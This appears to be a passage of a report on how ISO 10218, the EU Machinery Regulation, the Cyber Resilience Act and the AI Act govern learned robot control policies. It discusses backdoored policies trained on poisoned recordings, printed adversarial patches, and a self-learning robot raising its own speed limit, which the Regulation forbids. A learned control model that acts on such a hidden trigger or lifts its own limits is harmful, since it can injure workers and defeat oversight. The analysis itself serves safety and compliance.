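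ISO's forewords do not explain the limit. The committee member comes closest, writing that it is "always controversial" whether safety standards should cover cybersecurity or leave it to a separate discipline. He was glad to get something in, partly because new European rules on machinery put more emphasis on the subject. A3 presented the revision as a worker safety measure. There is also a practical case for the limit, because the committee can define a dangerous force for all robots but cannot specify the right container for every job.

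That case is reasonable for a safety standard, but it leaves protecting the robot's intended work to whoever adopts IEC 62443 voluntarily. The system integrity requirements in IEC 62443 apply to a program or model file whether or not tampering with it could hurt anyone. The committee is writing a technical report, ISO/TR 20218-3, which the member says will expand on the limited cybersecurity text. IBF Solutions expected the report at the end of 2025, but its article still described it as forthcoming when updated in September 2026.

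### What the standard leaves open about learned policies

Neither part has a heading on artificial intelligence or learned control. IDEC's *Behind the ISO 10218 series safety standards updates in 2025* (2026) names AI as one of the major developments in robotics since the last edition, but none of the new sections it lists is about AI. This may be because a speed limit or an emergency stop works the same way whatever computes the movement. Nelson Shea says the new edition requires more than 20 safety functions, up from only a few in the old one, and all of them can protect people from a learned policy's mistakes.

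The standard's approach to testing fits learned policies less well. It provides a high-speed manual mode solely for verifying programs, in which the operator holds an enabling switch and watches the arm run at speed. A successful run shows the path a fixed program will take next time, but a learned policy may take a different one.

The integrator therefore has to assess the arm as if it might go anywhere its limits allow. Part 2 includes rules for speed and separation monitoring, where sensors stop the arm if a person comes too close. In simplified form,

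distance = person's speed × (reaction time + stopping time) + arm's speed × reaction time + arm's stopping distance.

For example, a person might walk at 1.6 m/s toward an arm that is moving at 1 m/s and needs 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.4 seconds, over 0.2 m, to stop. The required separation distance is then 1.6 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.1 + 0.2 = 1.1 m, before allowances for sensor errors. If a fixed program only ever moved the arm away from the person, the last two terms might be dropped, leaving 0.8 m. The integrator can't count on a learned policy to move the arm only away from the person.

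ISO replaced "robot system" with "robot application" as the subject of Part 2, so that the assessment covers the workpieces and the task program as well as the machine. It also dropped the term "collaborative robot", because whether people can safely work with a robot depends on the whole application. If an integrator assesses an application for handling screws and the policy then makes the arm pick up a knife left on the table, the assessment no longer applies. A physical limit, such as a gripper that can't hold anything much larger than a screw, prevents this more dependably than further training.

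The closest official advice on learned control is the guidance on AI in operational technology that CISA and its partner agencies issued in December 2025. Its four principles are to understand AI and its risks, consider whether each use in the plant is justified, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and safe ways to fail. The guidance is voluntary and meant for critical infrastructure such as power and water. But it covers the quality and security of a model's data whether or not someone could get hurt, which makes it broader than ISO 10218 in the way that matters for the screw cell.

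The agencies want people to remain responsible for decisions and the plant to be able to keep running without the AI. Running without the AI is easy in the screw cell, where a worker could sort by hand for a shift. Human oversight is harder, because a policy sends new movement commands many times a second, too fast for anyone to approve each one. A supervisor can instead approve each new model file before the cell loads it and count a sample of sorted screws every hour.

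## What European law requires of robot makers

From 20 January 2027, the Machinery Regulation will require anyone who sells a new robot cell in the European Union to protect it against tampering that could injure someone. The regulation replaces a 2006 directive. Two other laws matter for learning robots. The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for products that connect to a device or network. The other is the AI Act, although most of it no longer applies directly to machinery after a 2026 amendment.

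| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | Makers must report exploited flaws (Cyber Resilience Act) |
| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation |
| 11 December 2027 | Remaining duties of the Cyber Resilience Act |
| 2 August 2028 at the latest | New AI requirements in the Machinery Regulation |

### The start date

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to the 29 May 2026 consolidated text of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023). The original text gave 14 January, but a correction later changed the date. The Cypriot labour inspectorate's summary in Politis' *Από αρχές 2027 σε εφαρμογή ο νέος Κανονισμός ΕΕ για τα μηχανήματα* still gives the earlier date.

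Trade associations asked for the security requirements to apply later. The European Commission answered in April that it foresaw no delay, according to the draft minutes of its *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026). In July 2026, lawmakers amended only the Regulation's provisions on AI, so the date did not change.

Machines that reached the market under the old rules stay legal, so the Regulation does little for robots already in factories. For new machines, it divides responsibility much as ISO 10218 does. The maker of a bare arm, which counts as "partly completed machinery", must meet the requirements relevant at that stage. The integrator, as the cell's manufacturer, must meet all the requirements. A factory that builds a cell for its own use is also a manufacturer.

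### Protection against corruption

Section 1.1.9 of Annex III covers tampering, which the Regulation calls corruption. Its first rule is that connecting another device to the machine, directly or remotely, must not lead to a hazardous situation. A network service that releases an arm's brakes on command from any computer is hard to reconcile with this rule. The Regulation also requires makers to design out hazards if they can, then add protection against those that remain, and only then warn users about the rest. Universal Robots' usual answer, that owners must secure their networks, would be a weaker defence under this requirement because advice to put the arm behind a firewall is a warning to users.

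Hardware that gives access to safety-critical software, such as a service port in the cabinet, must resist accidental and deliberate corruption, and the machine must collect evidence when someone interferes with that hardware.

Makers must also identify and protect the software and data that are critical for meeting the safety requirements. The speed limit is clearly critical, but a learned policy may not be. If the integrator shows that fences and speed limits keep people safe whatever the policy does, the policy's file is not critical to safety, so this duty does not cover it. The law could therefore require less protection for the policy in a cell with good safety functions.

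The machine must be able to show at any time which software it needs to operate safely. It must also collect evidence of every intervention in its software or change to its configuration, legitimate or not. The wording does not limit this second duty to safety-critical software, so it arguably covers a halved servo gain, a swapped pair of containers or a replaced model file. But an intruder who has taken over the whole controller, as the Milan researchers did, might also alter the log of these changes. The log would not show a backdoor that came with the model or a misleading sticker on the table.

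All these duties apply only where the machine has the corresponding hazard, and the Regulation defines a hazard as a potential source of injury or damage to health.

### Control systems that withstand attacks

Where appropriate to the circumstances and the risks, section 1.2.1 requires control systems to withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that lead to a hazardous situation. Attacks through default passwords and open network services are plainly foreseeable. Attacks with printed patches are a less clear case. Researchers have published enough on them that a maker could hardly claim ignorance, but a maker might argue that nobody is likely to place one inside a fenced cell. An employee with a grudge may not count as a "third party", but section 1.1.9 requires protection of critical software whoever tampers with it.

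The maker must set the limits of the safety functions as part of the risk assessment. Neither an operator nor the machine may then change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. For example, a robot that keeps learning on the job may not raise its own speed limit.

The control system must log interventions and the versions of safety software loaded after the sale, and keep each entry for five years. Machines with "self-evolving" behaviour must also record data on the decisions of their software-based safety systems and keep it for a year. Both records are only for proving compliance when a national authority asks for them, so these clauses give a factory no right to use them to investigate spoiled parts.

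Under the same section, no piece that the machine holds may fall, a rule that bears on the tampered FANUC and xArm policies. The hazard condition probably excuses a dropped screw, which hardly endangers anyone, though the rule read alone would not. But the same backdoor in an arm that lifts 6 kg castings next to a worker would be a breach.

### What is a robot's "defined task"?

Control systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that operate with varying levels of autonomy must not cause the machine to act "beyond its defined task and movement space". This is the closest the Regulation comes to prohibiting misdirection, but what it covers depends on two phrases that the Regulation does not define.

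The term "self-evolving" can be read narrowly or broadly. Most learned policies stop changing when training ends, so on the narrow reading they are not self-evolving. The Regulation's mentions of an "intended evolution" of behaviour and of a machine's "learning phase" support this reading. However, the Cypriot inspectorate describes the related rules on outside assessment as covering machines that use AI for safety functions, without saying whether the AI must keep changing. The broader reading suits the rule's purpose better, because a model that has stopped learning can be as hard to predict as one that is still learning. The narrow reading would also let a maker avoid the rule by switching off learning before delivery.

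The other phrase is "defined task". The movement space is easy to define and check, since software can compare the arm's position with a set of coordinates. For the task, the nearest definition is that of intended use, which means use according to the maker's instructions, so the maker largely decides what the task is.

That sounds like a loophole for a VLA that takes open instructions. Suppose a worker tells the arm to hand over a knife lying on the table. If the handbook defines the task as sorting screws, the request is clearly outside it. If the task is handling small metal parts, the request arguably falls within it, and if the task is following the operator's instructions, it certainly does.

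But a broad definition makes the maker's risk assessment harder, because the assessment must cover the whole intended use. A maker who sells a robot for any task has to show that the arm is safe with every object it can pick up, including the knife. For a strong arm working near people, that may be impossible. The rule therefore gives makers a reason to define tasks narrowly. A stored list of permitted jobs would satisfy it best. If the robot took free-form spoken instructions, some program would have to judge whether each request falls within the task, and that program would probably be another model that someone could mislead.

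The rule probably does not cover missorted screws. An arm that puts a black screw in the grey container is arguably doing its defined task badly rather than doing a different one. The hazard condition probably also limits the rule, because it governs the whole annex, although a factory could object that the "defined task" clause, unlike many of its neighbours, does not mention hazardous situations. A group of experts is drafting a guide to the Regulation with a part on AI, but it was unfinished in April 2026 and will not be binding.

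### When an outside body must assess the machine

For most robot cells, the maker checks compliance and signs the declaration itself. But the Regulation requires machine-learning systems with self-evolving behaviour that perform safety functions to be assessed by a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has approved to test and certify products. In the screw cell, the policy that moves the screws performs no safety function. A camera model that recognises the worker's hand and stops the arm does, and so would a learned safety filter. If the maker has built such a system into the cell, the notified body assesses only that system. The doubt about frozen models applies here too.

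Makers of conventional devices that detect people, and of logic units for safety functions, can assess their products without a notified body if they fully apply harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. European standards bodies write these standards at the Commission's request. According to the draft minutes, the relevant requirements include those on security. A maker whose scanner met every requirement of the old directive might still need a notified body in January 2027 because no standard yet covers security. A maker with a valid certificate under the old directive can get a supplementary one that covers only security, AI or both.

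### EN 50742

EN 50742 is the planned standard for sections 1.1.9 and 1.2.1. The Commission's expert group expected it to be published in October 2026. According to IBF Solutions' *Planned standard for protection against corruption*, last updated on 5 October, the final draft was out for its final vote. Makers who follow the standard will be legally presumed to comply only once the Commission lists it in the Official Journal. The standards bodies were trying to speed up the listing before January.

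Under the draft, makers list the parts whose corruption would affect safety, estimate how likely an attack is, and assign each safety function a level from 0, for completely isolated networks, to 3, for a highly probable attack. The estimate depends on how exposed the machine is, how capable the attackers are and how much time they have. In the screw cell, a speed limit that can be changed only inside a locked cabinet would get a lower level than one that the networked computer running the policy can reach.

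Makers can follow the draft's own method or IEC 62443. According to IBF Solutions, the measures include closing unused services, requiring strong authentication for safety settings, and starting only software the maker has signed. A machine that can't reasonably keep digital logs may use physical evidence, such as a broken seal.

According to IBF Solutions, the standard protects safety functions and is not intended for general IT security. A maker could apply all of it without protecting the rule that sends grey screws to the left.

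### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software whose expected use involves a direct or indirect data connection, including components sold separately, according to Budapest Business Journal's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). It would cover a robot arm and its controller, and probably a control policy sold as software.

The Act's reporting duties took effect on 11 September 2026, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026). When a maker learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, it must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. Makers do not have to report a flaw that nobody has exploited. The duties extend to products already on the market, so Universal Robots would have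 to report an attack on an arm it sold in 2020.

From 11 December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act also requires makers to assess security risks, ship products without known exploitable flaws, choose secure default settings and prevent unauthorised access. In proportion to the risks, they must protect data, commands, programs and settings against changes the user has not authorised. This duty applies even when nobody could be injured, so makers must protect against someone swapping the containers in the screw cell's program even if nobody is near the arm. The Act therefore covers much of what ISO 10218 and the Machinery Regulation leave out. It helps less against a printed pattern, which changes no program or setting.

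Makers must also fix flaws and supply security updates throughout a support period that reflects how long customers can expect to use the product. The period must be at least five years, unless the expected use is shorter. Five years would be hard to justify for an arm that customers expect to run for twelve. Owners of Universal Robots' arms would still face the same obstacles to installing updates.

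### The AI Act after the 2026 Omnibus

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and maintain it throughout their life. Makers must state the accuracy in the instructions. The system must cope with errors and faults in itself and its surroundings, and if it keeps learning, its own flawed outputs must not corrupt later training. The cybersecurity provisions require makers, where appropriate, to take measures to prevent, detect and respond to the attacks that matter for learned policies: tampered training data, tampered pretrained components, and inputs designed to make a model err.

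An AI system in a machine is high-risk only if it is either a safety component or the machine itself, and the law also requires an outside body to assess it. The camera model that protects the worker's hand would normally meet this test. The screw-moving policy is probably not high-risk, so Article 15 would not protect the cell against the backdoors tested on the FANUC and xArm.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed the definition of a safety component. The definition now excludes, for example, systems that serve only automation or performance, and quality checks unrelated to safety. It still includes components whose failure endangers people or property. If a robot's learned policy could swing a heavy arm at a person, the maker would therefore need other safeguards to argue that the policy is not a safety component.

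The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. For machinery, it removed most of the AI Act's direct effect. Instead, the Commission must add requirements matching the Act's, including those of Article 15, to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* reproduces the amendment, which lets makers rely on standards written for the AI Act until machinery has its own.

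*Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, a European Trade Union Confederation article in Social Europe, objects that this leaves machinery without equivalent AI rules for up to two years. The objection is partly right, because standards can't replace a legal duty that does not exist yet. But the high-risk duties for products were originally not due before August 2027, and the Omnibus moved them to August 2028 for other products too. In the meantime, makers of learned safety functions still need a notified body. The greater risk is that the Commission misses its deadline, because the AI Act's high-risk duties would not apply to machinery as a fallback.

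### A tampered policy in a robot sold in 2028

Suppose an integrator sells a screwdriving cell in October 2028. The arm comes from one company and the policy that controls it from another, which trained the policy partly on recordings it had bought. Someone had altered a few of these recordings, and the policy misbehaves when a certain tool lies on the workbench. The table shows who would probably have which duties.

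| Party | Machinery Regulation | Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|
| Arm maker | Protect the arm's connections, safety settings and software | Secure and update the arm |
| Integrator | Assess the whole cell, define its task, keep people safe and log changes | Secure and update the cell, and check the components it buys |
| Model supplier | None, unless the model performs a safety function | Probably secure and update the model, if sold separately |
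| Factory | None as a mere user | None as a mere user |

If the trigger makes the arm swing at a worker, the integrator bears most of the responsibility under the Machinery Regulation, because the cell should have kept the worker safe whatever the policy commanded. The integrator must correct, withdraw or recall the cell and tell the authorities about the risk. It can't defend the design on the grounds that someone else tampered with the data.

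If the trigger only makes the arm drop screws, the Machinery Regulation does little to help the factory. The Cyber Resilience Act helps more, but mainly after someone discovers the backdoor. The supplier would then have to repair the model. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that further training on clean recordings may not be enough, so the supplier might have to train a new policy from data it trusts. The integrator would have to show that it took reasonable care in choosing the model, and a record of where the training data came from would help. Compensation for the lost production would depend largely on the contract.

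The machine's log would show that nobody had replaced the model since delivery. That would point to the model supplier or its data, but could not show which was at fault.

Anyone who substantially modifies a machine, including the factory using it, counts as its manufacturer. A modification is substantial only if the original maker did not plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and it requires either new guards that affect the safety controls or measures to keep the machine stable or strong. Retraining the policy on new screws would rarely qualify. Giving the arm a cutting tool might, if the cell then needed new guards.

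### Industry's objections

In January 2026, several trade associations asked the Commission to postpone the Machinery Regulation's security requirements to 11 December 2027. CECIMO's *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity provisions* (2026), from the association of European machine-tool makers and its partners, argues that companies will have to meet two overlapping sets of rules within eleven months. It puts the cost at more than €1 million for each platform, the common design behind a family of machines. The listed items are

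€20,000 + €30,000 + €20,000 + €60,000 + €1,200,000 = €1,330,000,

and 90% of that is six full-time staff for two years. The associations do not show how much of this work makers would have to do anyway for the Cyber Resilience Act. They also mention manufacturers facing an extra €5 million, but say that 70% of these costs are unavoidable, which suggests that a delay would save much less than the headline figure.

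Their complaint about late standards is stronger. Annexes to the European Commission's standardisation request set a deadline of 20 January 2026 for a standard on protection against corruption. That standard, EN 50742, was still in its final vote in October, about fifteen weeks before the rules start.

The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) had opposed an earlier version of the request, which also sought at least two more years for the outside assessment of AI. It argued that companies had known about the requirements for years, that unprepared companies would not use extra time well, and that buyers would not be able to tell protected machines from unprotected ones. It also noted that notified bodies can work without harmonised standards by checking against the state of the art. According to IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements*, the associations dropped the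 AI part of their request without giving a reason.

The unions have the stronger argument against a delay. Arms sold in 2027 will run for many years, and a delay would have let makers sell them without a legal duty to protect them against dangerous tampering. Makers can already work from IEC 62443, and the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises them to base risk assessments on current technical standards until harmonised ones arrive. The lack of a harmonised standard will be hardest on makers that must use a notified body as a result, especially small companies that have never needed one.

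### The United States and China

The United States has no federal counterpart to the Machinery Regulation. The US version of ISO 10218 and CISA's guidance are voluntary. Federal workplace safety law places its general duty to remove recognised hazards on the employer who runs the robot, not on its maker.

China is stricter than the EU about reporting security flaws. Since September 2021, Chinese rules have required suppliers of network products to report a flaw to a government platform within two days of learning of it, whether or not anyone has exploited it.
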